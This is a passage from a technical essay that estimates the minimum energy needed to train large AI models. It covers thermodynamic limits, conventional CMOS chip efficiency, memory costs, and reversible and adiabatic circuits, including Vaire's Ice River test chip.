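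In a year at full power, the machine could complete about 110,000 runs of that size. But if the computing used for the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, then a little over seven years later, around the end of 2032, the largest run would need more computing than the machine could do in a year.

The calculation allows no energy for moving numbers between memory and processor, which uses a lot of energy in today's chips, or for keeping time, correcting errors, converting power or removing heat. It also assumes that erasing a bit quickly takes no more energy than erasing it slowly. The machine would also have to be very large. If each memory element erased a billion bits a second, it would need 1.7 × 10^16 of them, over 100 times the number of bits needed to store V4-Pro during training. A machine that took a year to do the training could be smaller, because it would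 need only about a hundred-thousandth as many erasures per second.

Cooling the machine would not reduce the minimum energy it needs. At 3 K, erasing a bit releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat to a room at 300 K, so the total energy is the same as without cooling.

### Does learning have a cost of its own?

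So far, we have treated training like any other arithmetic. But training also produces parameters that hold information about the training data, and storing that information might have its own minimum energy requirement.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a system that reuses its memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it learns. The paper also shows that this minimum can seem to disappear if the accounting leaves out the heat released in preparing the memory. A machine given blank memory can copy information into it with reversible operations and release almost no heat, but erasing that memory beforehand releases at least kT ln 2 per bit. If each of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters held 16 bits of learned information, the minimum would be only about 7 × 10^-8 joules.

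Tkachenko reaches a similar figure for a very different machine, an imaginary neural network made of moving parts. Each artificial neuron is a part that a spring pulls towards a position set by the neurons in the previous layer. When every part is in the right position, no spring is stretched. If the input changes slowly, the parts follow it without stretching the springs noticeably, and the network reaches its new answer without releasing heat. Slow inference therefore has no minimum energy loss. Faster inference loses energy to friction. At the highest speed that still gives correct answers, the network releases about kT of heat for each neuron in its widest layer, however many parameters it has.

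To train this network, an operator holds both the input and the correct output in place. The springs in between can't all relax, and the strain in them measures the network's error. The parameters gradually shift to relieve the strain. Thermal motion jostles each parameter with an energy of around kT, so training has to relieve at least that much strain energy per parameter, or the noise overwhelms what the network has learned. The relieved energy turns into heat, as does some energy wasted when different examples pull a parameter in different directions. Tkachenko estimates the total at a few kT per parameter, and training more slowly doesn't reduce it.

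The paper compares the energy per training token for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3:

| Machine | Energy per training token (J) |
|---|---|
| Current hardware | 10^-1 |
| Digital machine at the Landauer limit, 16 bits per operation | 10^-8 |
| Spring network at its highest useful speed | 10^-14 |
| Spring network, infinitely slow | 10^-22 |

Only the orders of magnitude are meaningful here. V3's reported chip-hours, at 700 watts per chip, work out to nearly 0.5 joules per token, so the first entry is somewhat low. The last entry is so small because the network uses energy to set its final parameter values only once, and Tkachenko divides that energy by 15 trillion tokens. A digital machine, by contrast, has to erase its intermediate results for every token.

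Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a network with 1,510 parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the energy used for inference came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. When it changed too fast, the network did no better than guessing. Learning failed completely below a threshold of about kT per parameter, as predicted. "A few kT per parameter" is therefore the minimum energy for learning anything at all. Tkachenko's fitted curve implies that getting within one percentage point of the network's best accuracy, about 91%, takes more than 50,000 times the threshold energy. For V4-Pro, even 50,000 times the threshold would be less than a thousandth of a joule, though nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for a network a billion times larger.

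The theory also covers only part of a language model. It leaves out attention and the energy needed to hold the parameters in place after training. It also omits control, measurement and data conversion, which Tkachenko acknowledges dominate energy use in real machines. Digital models have two further advantages. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parameters for each token, and copying a finished digital model takes almost no energy, whereas each spring network would need its own training.

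### The cost of discarding the data

For a digital machine, the minimum energy needed for learning can depend on the amount of data instead of the number of parameters. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) calculates this minimum for a model with one parameter, the slope of a straight line fitted to a set of points. The machine loads the points, calculates the slope, keeps it and erases everything else. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 times the difference between the information in the points and the information in the slope.

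Each point consists of two 32-bit numbers that together hold about 52 bits of information, since some exponents hardly ever occur. The slope is only one number, so the minimum energy rises almost in proportion to the number of points. Fitting a line to 1,000 points takes at least 1.5 × 10^-16 joules. About 90% of this energy comes from the numbers' significant digits, so lower precision would reduce it nearly in proportion. Less noisy data would also reduce it a little, because one number in each pair would then be partly predictable from the other.

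In Tkachenko's spring network, by contrast, the energy needed to present data approaches zero as the network runs more slowly. The two results are compatible because the network receives its inputs from outside, and Tkachenko doesn't count the energy needed to clear the memory that supplied them. Takahashi and Hayashi's argument about blank memory suggests that a complete account should include that energy.

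D'Ambrosia and colleagues ignore everything the machine erases between loading the data and storing the result. If we count the same way, erasing V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, at 12 bits each, would take about a millionth of a joule. If each operation erases 10 bits, the pretraining takes at least 280,000 joules. Almost all of the digital minimum therefore comes from erasing intermediate results, which a machine doesn't have to do if it can run its calculations backwards.

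## The best possible conventional chip

Today's chips use far more energy than erasing their bits requires, because of how their circuits represent a bit. In CMOS, a wire at the supply voltage stands for 1 and a wire at zero volts stands for 0. To turn a 0 into a 1, a transistor connects the wire to the supply, and charge flows in. To turn the 1 back into a 0, another transistor connects the wire to ground, and the charge drains out. All the energy the supply used to move the charge ends up as heat.

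Smaller transistors, shorter wires and lower voltages all reduce that heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for the limit of such improvements in 4-bit arithmetic, about 300 times the peak efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin. Running on 50 kilowatts, chips that efficient could do Grok 4's training in under a month if fetching data took no energy. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) projects only about a tenfold further improvement, which would not be enough.

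### Six ranges

Ho and colleagues' model has one term for switching transistors and another for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge that a wire holds per volt. Charging a wire of capacitance C to voltage V and then discharging it releases CV² of heat. For each quantity, the paper gives a range for the best chip anyone could build. The midpoints below are geometric, so the ratio of the midpoint to the low end equals the ratio of the high end to the midpoint.

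| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 6.3 × 10^-11 farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres (nm) | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.245 volts |

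The energy per switch has to be well above kT, or thermal motion would flip bits at random. The paper gives kT ln 2 as 4 × 10^-21 J, but that is the value of kT, and kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10^-21 J. The error doesn't affect the result, because the range comes from earlier studies of reliable switching. Its low end, about 7 kT, looks too optimistic, since thermal motion would carry a bit over a barrier of that height about once in 1,400 attempts. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (aJ), which is in the upper half of the range. Today's best transistors use 30 to 50 aJ, so reaching even the high end of the range, 1 aJ, would require at least a 30-fold improvement.

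Ho and colleagues estimate the number of switches from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which take 368 transistors, or perhaps 300 in a tighter design. In a typical circuit only about a tenth of the transistors switch at each step, so the low estimate is 30. For the high estimate of 3,000, they assume that all 300 switch and that the circuits controlling the multiplier need ten times as many transistors as the multiplier does. The H100 seems to have about that much overhead. It has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion steps a second, which works out to 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per step. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

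Each switch also charges at least one wire. The capacitance of a metre of wire on a chip has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads since at least 2007, and every way of lowering it faces obstacles. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signals. Better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance at most fourfold, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip larger, so signals have further to travel, and even light covers only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle. Reaching the low end of the range, a tenth of today's value, would therefore take several difficult improvements at once.

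Wire length depends on how tightly transistors fit together. Ho and colleagues infer from the H100's power and clock rate that it has about 240 nm of wire per transistor, five times the 48 nm between neighbouring gates in current manufacturing. They use the same ratio to estimate the wire length per transistor in the best possible chip. Their high estimate is 190 nm, based on the industry's forecast of 38 nm between gates in 2037. Their low estimate is 12.5 nm, based on a transistor 2.5 nm wide, whose gate would be about as wide as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

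### Why the voltage can't fall to zero

Voltage has the greatest effect on the energy used by wires, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and halving that would cut the energy to a quarter.

But a transistor never turns off completely. At room temperature, lowering its control voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current at most tenfold. A transistor on a 0.1-volt supply can therefore pass at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off. The theoretical minimum supply voltage for a working circuit is 36 millivolts, where the ratio is only 4. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved.

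Published estimates of the practical minimum voltage range from 0.2 to 0.5 volts. A typical multiplying circuit uses the least energy per operation at 0.2 volts. Below that, it becomes so slow that the energy lost to leakage during each step outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. The 0.5-volt estimate allows 0.2 volts to control leakage and 0.3 volts to drive the circuit quickly enough. The paper's range includes both estimates.

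Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* describes a transistor that beats the 60-millivolt limit, reportedly without serious drawbacks in other respects. If manufacturers could make billions of these reliably, chips could more easily run at voltages near the low end of the range.

Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the final model. At an older figure for leakage per transistor, an H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts, nearly three-quarters of the chip's power. Newer transistors, whose gates surround the channel on several sides, leak so little that the total would be about 0.01 watts.

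Very low leakage and very low voltage together make transistors slow, though. With the paper's forecast for future leakage, at most 3 × 10^-15 amps per transistor, and a supply of 0.1 volts, a transistor could pass no more than 1.4 × 10^-13 amps when on. It would take about two microseconds to charge a wire of average size. A chip built that way would run thousands of times more slowly than an H100, so the most efficient combinations in the model would need enormous numbers of very slow chips.

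### From the midpoints to 4.7 × 10^15

With every quantity at its midpoint, the two terms come out nearly equal:

transistors: 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 J

wires: 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.245² ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 J

Multiplying the midpoints gives a total of about 1.1 × 10^-16 J per operation, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP/J. That efficiency is twice the paper's central figure, because Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random values from the ranges, added up the energy for each draw, and took the geometric mean of the results.

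Adding two uncertain terms pushes that mean towards higher energy. Suppose that in one draw the transistors use ten times their midpoint energy and the wires a tenth of theirs. The total is then about five times the midpoint total, and it is about the same if the wires are high and the transistors low. The chip is very efficient only when both terms are low, which happens less often. Ho and colleagues also let some of the quantities vary together, since nobody knows how voltage, wire length and capacitance depend on one another. This widens the spread and pushes the mean a little further.

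The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5. One standard deviation either way gives 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J in FP4.

To convert the limit to 16-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, because multiplying two 4-bit numbers bit by bit takes 16 small multiplications and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. This may be too low, because FP16 numbers have only 11 significant bits. Multiplying those takes 121 small multiplications instead of 256, which would roughly double the limit. The limit could also be too high, because half the operations in training are additions to running totals, which chips keep in longer formats. A simple 16-bit adder takes about 450 transistors, more than the 4-bit multiplier.

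### How far 2026 chips are from the limit

The paper compares its FP16 limit with the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J and finds room for a 207-fold improvement. In their summary of the work, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

The gap in FP16 has hardly changed after four years of new chips. Rubin's peak is about 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, still 170 times below the limit. The gap in FP4 is larger, about 310-fold, because Rubin does only nine times as many operations per joule in FP4 as in FP16, while the limit in the model is 16 times higher. Rubin's FP4 peak is only 19 times below the FP16 limit, but that ratio compares different kinds of operation.

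If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, FP4 chips would reach the central limit in about 17 years. Conventional chips would probably fall short of the US Department of Energy's 1,000-fold target, which is well beyond that limit.

### Under a month, on paper

Fifty kilowatts of the central FP4 chip would compute at 2.35 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take:

5 × 10^26 FLOP / (2.35 × 10^20 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 s, or 25 days

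In FP16 the run would take 13 months, so the chip falls just short of the frontier yardstick of 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP/J. Both times assume that the chips always run at their peak rate and that nothing else in the house uses power. For 20 Rubins at 40% utilisation, delivered efficiency was about 37% of the peak. The table applies the same losses to the future chip.

| Chip | Peak FLOP/J | Grok 4 at peak | Grok 4 with Rubin's losses | V4-Pro's pretraining with Rubin's losses |
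|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, central estimate | 4.7 × 10^15 | 25 days | 67 days | 31 hours |
| FP4, one standard deviation lower | 9.4 × 10^14 | 4 months | 11 months | 6.5 days |
| FP16, central estimate | 2.9 × 10^14 | 13 months | 2.9 years | 3 weeks |
| FP16, one standard deviation lower | 5.9 × 10^13 | 5.4 years | 15 years | 3.4 months |

V4-Pro fits the one-year budget in every row. If the model's results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the FP4 limit is high enough to train Grok 4 in a year with Rubin's losses, and about a 25% chance for the FP16 limit. These odds assume the model is correct, and they describe what is possible, not whether a manufacturer will ever achieve it.

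### The cost of fetching a number

The model mostly leaves out memory. Ho and colleagues treat the short wires inside an arithmetic circuit as typical of the whole chip, but real chips also send data over much longer wires. By their figures for present hardware, moving a bit across a chip takes about 0.6 pJ and fetching one from a separate memory chip takes about 5 pJ.

At 5 pJ per bit, fetching a 4-bit number takes 20 pJ. At the central limit, an operation on it takes 0.21 femtojoules (1 femtojoule, or fJ, is 10^-15 J). Dividing one by the other:

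20 pJ / 0.21 fJ ≈ 94,000

The chip would have to use each number it fetched for nearly 100,000 operations before arithmetic used more energy than memory. Rubin needs only about 900 operations per 4-bit number to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

A chip can reuse numbers that often only if it works on very large blocks of data. To multiply two grids, it would have to compute a block of results 94,000 numbers wide and 94,000 high, and hold all 8.8 billion running totals beside the arithmetic circuits. At 2 bytes each, the totals would take up 18 gigabytes. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a blogger's review of forecasts made in 2021, gives the density of on-chip memory in the newest manufacturing processes as 38 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, the totals would cover about 3,700 square millimetres, the area of four or five H100s. The review also finds that this kind of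 memory has almost stopped shrinking.

Language models also limit how often a chip can reuse a number. In V4-Pro, each grid in an expert takes in 7,168 numbers per token and puts out 3,072, or the reverse. Even if the parameters never leave the chip, that is 10,240 numbers moved for 44 million operations, or about 4,300 operations per number. If every intermediate result went out to memory and back, memory would use 22 times as much energy as arithmetic, and efficiency would fall to about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/J, below the frontier yardstick.

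Grok 4's training could still fit into one year if memory used most of the energy. The one-year budget allows 3.2 fJ per operation, and arithmetic at the limit needs only 0.21 fJ. If memory used the rest, each number fetched would have to be used in about 6,800 operations. A chip that ran all three of an expert's grids before sending the result to memory would get about 9,200 operations per number. Placing memory closer to the processor could also reduce the energy per fetch. Storing a bit in a memory cell takes only about 10 fJ, a five-hundredth of the energy needed to fetch one, and much of that difference could be saved.

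### Why other estimates are lower

Michael Frank, who worked on reversible circuits at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, said in a 2023 talk with Alexander Edwards that the energy efficiency of conventional CMOS was only about ten times below its limit. An industry forecast shows a twofold improvement by 2037. Frank and Edwards think lower voltages might improve efficiency by another factor of 4 or so before thermal noise becomes a problem. In their conclusion, they put the possible improvement at 2- to 12-fold.

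They put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at roughly the energy of one synapse firing in the brain, which they estimate at 29 fJ. Dividing by 4 to convert to 4-bit numbers, following Ho and colleagues' method, gives 7 fJ per operation, or 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J. Even at peak, that is less than half the frontier yardstick.

One of the paper's supporting figures is wrong, but the error doesn't change the conclusion. The paper gives 253 fJ for an 8-bit operation on an H100, while the chip rate and power listed beside it work out to 177 fJ. That rate also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The dense rate, which excludes them, gives about 350 fJ, 12 times the paper's limit.

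Jacob Cannell, who has written at length online about the efficiency of chips and brains, considers about 1 fJ per low-precision operation achievable, with most of the energy going to moving data. His estimate falls between the other two.

| Estimate | Energy per switching event | Energy per 4-bit operation | Peak FLOP/J | Grok 4 on 50 kW at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.36 aJ | 0.21 fJ | 4.7 × 10^15 | 25 days |
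| Cannell | 2 aJ | 1 fJ | 10^15 | 4 months |
| Frank and Edwards | 40 aJ | about 7 fJ | 1.4 × 10^14 | 2.3 years |

Most of the disagreement is about the energy of a switching event. In Ho and colleagues' model, an event is one transistor switching and one short wire charging, which takes 0.36 aJ at the midpoints. Frank and Edwards count a whole logic gate, including its internal wiring and its connections to the gates it drives. With this wiring, a gate uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its transistors alone. They calculate that a gate at the end of the industry forecast will use 240 aJ at normal voltage and about 40 aJ at 0.245 volts.

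The midpoint of Ho and colleagues' voltage range also happens to be 0.245 volts. At that voltage, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 110. A little of this difference arises because a gate contains several transistors, but most of it comes from how much charge each event moves. Frank and Edwards assume transistors and wiring like those in the industry's plans, while Ho and colleagues let both shrink towards the size of atoms.

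The same assumption explains most of Ho and colleagues' 207-fold improvement. If a tenth of the H100's transistors switch at each step, each switch takes about 48 aJ, including its share of the wiring. The model's midpoint for this energy is about 130 times lower, so low that charging an average wire moves only about five electrons. Manufacturers probably could not make billions of transistors alike enough to work reliably with so little charge, and the model does not account for differences between transistors.

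Frank and Edwards' limit is not a law of physics, because the 30- to 40-fold overhead reflects how engineers now lay out gates, and a better layout could reduce it. The talk also promotes reversible circuits, which look more attractive if conventional ones have little room left to improve, although its transistor figures come from the industry's own forecast.

Their limit also leaves out improvements in architecture, the way a chip arranges and uses its circuits. Frank and Edwards compare the fastest supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and find that efficiency rose about 42,000-fold. Better transistors account for a factor of 200 and better architecture for a factor of 208. With Rubin's losses, a chip at the limit would need a sixfold gain from architecture to train Grok 4 in a year. Architecture improved by more than that in an average decade of that period, but some of the gain came from specialised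 arithmetic circuits, which AI chips already have.

Frank and Edwards' figure is therefore the better guide to what manufacturers will reach by the late 2030s, while Ho and colleagues' figure is the better guide to what physics might allow. By either estimate, a household could pretrain V4-Pro within a year. A Grok 4-sized run needs either much smaller switches than the industry plans to make or a chip that wastes far fewer switches.

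### What the industry plans to build

Frank and Edwards took their forecast from the 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which engineers from chip companies and universities prepare together. The roadmap's chapter on mainstream chips covers the next 15 years, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024). IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists an update for 2025.

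Some of the plans have been delayed. *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that an earlier version of the roadmap had wires reaching a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm in 2028, and that the date is now 2033. According to the roadmap, this is because manufacturers have found other ways to improve chips, such as combining several in one package and moving the power supply wires to the back. The post leaves open whether the delay means that shrinking has reached a limit or that engineers keep finding easier gains elsewhere.

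Imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing methods with the large chip companies, expects the distance between gates to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Later chip generations depend on new transistor designs instead. If the distance between gates stays near today's value, the wires will also stay near their current length, which is at the inefficient end of Ho and colleagues' range.

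Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reached a similar date by fitting a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all the progress in speed. Assuming a limit on how small transistors can get, the model predicts that GPU speeds will level off between 2027 and 2035. It predicts the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, not efficiency, and leaves out stacked chips, so it doesn't rule out further gains per joule. But reaching the central FP4 limit would take 17 years of steady improvement, which would extend well past the date when transistors are likely to stop shrinking.

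Progress so far fits a more cautious forecast. In 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that chips would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a 100-fold gain. In 2025, the blogger asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate the progress. Its rough estimate was a 2.9-fold gain at constant precision, on course for about 8-fold by 2028. A 100-fold gain by then now looks very unlikely.

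### Slower chips at lower voltage

Chip makers could save energy now by running their chips more slowly. A slower chip needs less voltage, so each operation takes less energy. Makers rarely do this because a buyer would need twice as many chips to do the same work at half the clock rate, and chips cost much more than electricity. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues estimate that powering one for five years would cost about $3,000.

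This came up in an online argument over Cannell's figures. Cannell used the power, clock rate and transistor count of a fast graphics card to calculate that each switch took about 5 aJ, close to the supposed minimum of 2 aJ. Another commenter did the same calculation for a phone chip, which runs at a lower voltage and clock rate, and got 0.45 aJ. This was below the minimum, so either the minimum or the method had to be wrong.

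The more likely cause is the method, which assumed in both calculations that half of all transistors switch at every step. If a tenth switch, as in Ho and colleagues' model, the estimate is about 2.3 aJ for the phone chip, just above Cannell's minimum, and 27 aJ for the graphics card. By these estimates, the card could become 13 times more efficient before reaching the minimum. Judging by the phone chip, a slower clock and lower voltage could provide much of that improvement.

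Manufacturers are also designing transistors for lower voltages. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that the newest process from TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, does especially well below 0.6 volts, where it gains 20% in speed.

Frank and Edwards calculated that a conventional gate at the end of the roadmap would use just under 10 aJ if designers lowered the voltage as far as is useful, about 25 times less than at normal voltage and 50 times less than in 2022. A 50-fold saving on the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, converted to 4 bits, would give about 6 × 10^14 FLOP/J at peak, nearly twice the frontier yardstick.

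But each chip in that calculation draws only a hundredth of a watt, so using the full 50 kW would take five million of them. Thermal noise could also disturb the transistors at such a low voltage, so Frank and Edwards don't count the whole saving in their limit. They propose using a safer voltage and recovering most of the energy in each charged wire before it turns into heat.

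## Reversible and superconducting circuits

Ordinary chips lose CV² of energy each time they charge and discharge a wire, because they do both abruptly. Half becomes heat in the transistor while the wire charges, whatever the transistor's resistance, and the other half becomes heat when the wire discharges to ground. A supply whose voltage rises and falls gradually can avoid most of both losses.

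### Charging a wire slowly

Suppose the supply voltage climbs from zero to V over a time t. The wire's voltage follows just behind, so the charge, CV, never crosses a large voltage difference, and the current stays steady at CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the ramp releases:

heat = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

RC, the resistance times the capacitance, is roughly how long the wire takes to respond to a sudden change in voltage. The formula holds when t is much longer than RC. A ramp lasting 100 RC loses CV²/100, a fiftieth of the ½CV² that an abrupt switch loses. Engineers call this slow ramping adiabatic switching.

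The supply voltage ramps back down to empty the wire, and the charge flows back to the supply. An ordinary power supply can't reuse that charge, so an adiabatic chip needs a resonator to serve as both its power supply and its clock. In a resonator, energy moves back and forth between the wires and a coil.

Frank's group at Sandia designed a resonator that adds several frequencies to make a wave with sloping sides and flat tops. The flat parts hold each gate's inputs steady while the next gate switches. In simulations with a simple load, Frank and Edwards report a quality factor of about 3,000, which means the resonator lost about 0.2% of its stored energy per cycle.

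### Why the circuit has to run backwards

The supply can discharge a wire with little energy loss only if it starts at the wire's voltage. It must ramp down from V if the wire holds a 1, and needs no ramp if the wire holds a 0. If the circuit has no record of which value the wire holds, it can only connect the wire to ground and lose the energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for adiabatic circuits, explains that the charge can return to the supply only if the circuit reverses the calculation that put it on the wire.

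Adiabatic chips therefore need reversible logic. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?*, a reversible gate must have as many outputs as inputs, and each combination of inputs must produce a different combination of outputs. An AND gate is not reversible because it has two inputs and only one output.

The Toffoli gate does the same job reversibly. It has three inputs, A, B and C. A and B pass through unchanged, and C flips only if A and B are both 1. If C starts at 0, it ends up as A AND B:

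| Inputs A, B, C | Outputs A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last column now identifies the inputs in every case. Applying the gate again turns 1, 1, 1 back into 1, 1, 0, which restores the blank third bit. The Fredkin gate, which is also reversible, passes one bit through and swaps the other two if that bit is 1. It never changes the number of 1s, and with a 0 as its third input, it also calculates an AND.

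Both gates need a blank bit for each result and keep the old inputs, so a long calculation would soon fill the memory with leftover bits. At 10 bits per operation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would leave 5 × 10^27 bits, about 30 trillion times the memory needed to train V4-Pro. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts that Landauer gave up on reversible computing for this reason.

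In 1973 Bennett showed how to avoid the problem. The computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the result into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which erases the intermediate results reversibly. This takes about twice as many steps. In 1989 he showed that a designer can trade memory against time.

The arithmetic in AI training suits this method well. To add 3 × 5 to a running total of 40, a reversible circuit computes 15 in scratch space, adds it to the total to make 55, and runs the multiplier backwards to clear the 15. It ends with 3, 5 and 55 and has erased nothing. Floating-point addition suits the method less well because rounding discards some digits, which the circuit would have to either keep or erase.

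A training machine wouldn't need to be fully reversible. V4-Pro's experts perform about 4,300 operations for each number that enters or leaves a grid. Suppose the machine erased only those numbers, at 16 bits each, and lost 240 attojoules (aJ) per bit, as an ordinary gate would at the end of the industry roadmap. The erasures would then use under 1 aJ per operation, while training Grok 4 in one year on 50 kilowatts allows about 3,200 aJ.

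### How many chips would it take?

Halving the speed of an adiabatic chip halves the heat from each operation, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Two chips running at half speed do the work of the original on half its power. Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the exact relationship between speed and heat in 2022. Quanta Magazine points out that using more, slower chips suits AI because AI calculations divide easily among many chips. But it takes a very large number of these slower chips to use the full 50 kW.

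Today, 50 kW can run 20 Rubin chips. An abrupt switch takes about 5 RC to settle, so a ramp of 100 RC would take 20 times as long. It would also release a fiftieth of the heat, which would cut each chip's power by a factor of 1,000 (20 × 50). The same 50 kW could then run 20,000 chips, which together would switch 50 times as often as the original 20. If running calculations backwards doubles the number of switches per operation, the chips would do roughly 25 times as many operations.

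| Ramp | Heat saved per switch | Chips on 50 kW | Delivered FLOP/J in FP4 | V4-Pro's pretraining | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 RC | 5-fold | 200 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 5 months | 23 years |
| 100 RC | 50-fold | 20,000 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 16 days | 2.3 years |
| 230 RC | 115-fold | about 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^14 | 7 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 RC | 500-fold | 2 million | 1.4 × 10^15 | 39 hours | 12 weeks |

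The third row meets the frontier yardstick with about half as many chips as xAI's cluster had. At $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2023, even the 20,000 chips in the second row would cost $600 million, more than Grok 4's entire training run. The chips would run cool enough for makers to stack them closely, which would save space and shorten the wires between them, but buyers would still have to pay for the same amount of silicon.

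The table's figures apply to a chip whose energy all goes into switching, where the resonator can recover it. In a real chip, some of the energy goes elsewhere, and that share limits the total gain. Rubin in FP4 needs a 57-fold saving to reach the frontier yardstick, so the energy the resonator can't recover must be less than 1.8% of present use. That includes energy for memory, links between chips, cooling and any logic that stays conventional.

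### The case from Sandia

Slowing the circuit saves energy only up to a point, because slower operations give the transistors more time to leak. According to Frank and Edwards, the most efficient speed is the one at which leakage makes up half of the total loss. They modelled adiabatic gates built with the transistors in the industry's roadmap, and chose the voltage, speed and density that gave the most switching per unit of power.

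At the end of the roadmap, their adiabatic gate loses about 0.1 aJ per switching event. A conventional gate at the same 0.245 volts loses 40 aJ, or 405 times as much. The ratio falls to about 100 if the conventional gate runs at its own most efficient voltage, though thermal noise might make it unreliable there.

The 40 aJ gate corresponds to about 7 fJ per 4-bit operation. Dividing that by 405, then doubling it to allow for running the calculation backwards, gives about 35 aJ per operation, or 2.9 × 10^16 FLOP/J. That is 90 times the frontier yardstick, so the logic for a year-long Grok 4 run would draw about 550 watts on average. In the model, each chip draws a hundredth of a watt, so the run would need 55,000 chips.

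This is the strongest case for reversible circuits, because it uses transistors the industry already plans to make. In principle, the gains could be even larger. Sandia National Laboratories (2022) says no limit is yet known on how many operations a reversible computer could do per joule.

However, Frank and Edwards call the results preliminary. The model leaves out both the extra circuitry that reversible designs need and the current that leaks through the transistors' control terminals. The low voltage may also leave too little protection from noise.

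Earlier simulations of simple circuits in Sandia's own, much older manufacturing processes also gave losses of only a few attojoules (aJ) per transistor. Switching the same wires abruptly at 1.8 volts would lose about 16,000 aJ. The group sent a test chip for manufacture in August 2020, but the figures in the talk come from models and simulations.

### What Vaire has measured

Frank now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley and Rodolfo Rosini founded in 2021 to sell reversible chips. Its first test chip, Ice River, puts reversible logic and a resonator on the same piece of silicon. Frank says it is the first physical chip to do so. In an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

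Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detail, based on a report in EE Times. Vaire made the chip in a 22 nm process and ran it at 500 MHz. The energy recovery factor was 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, which does no computing. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy the logic uses divided by the energy lost per cycle. The share recovered is therefore:

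1 − 1/1.41 ≈ 29% for the adder, and 1 − 1/1.77 ≈ 44% for the capacitors

The adder's share matches the 30% saving. One of Quantum Zeitgeist's headings gives 1.77 as "177 Fold", which is 100 times too large.

Some earlier publicity claimed more. In May, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire's technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but noted that nobody had independently verified this. eeNews Europe describes the 50% figure as a simulation result. The figure also covered only the resonator and left out other significant energy use, as Vaire acknowledged in BeBeez's *Vaire Computing tapes out demo chip* (2025).

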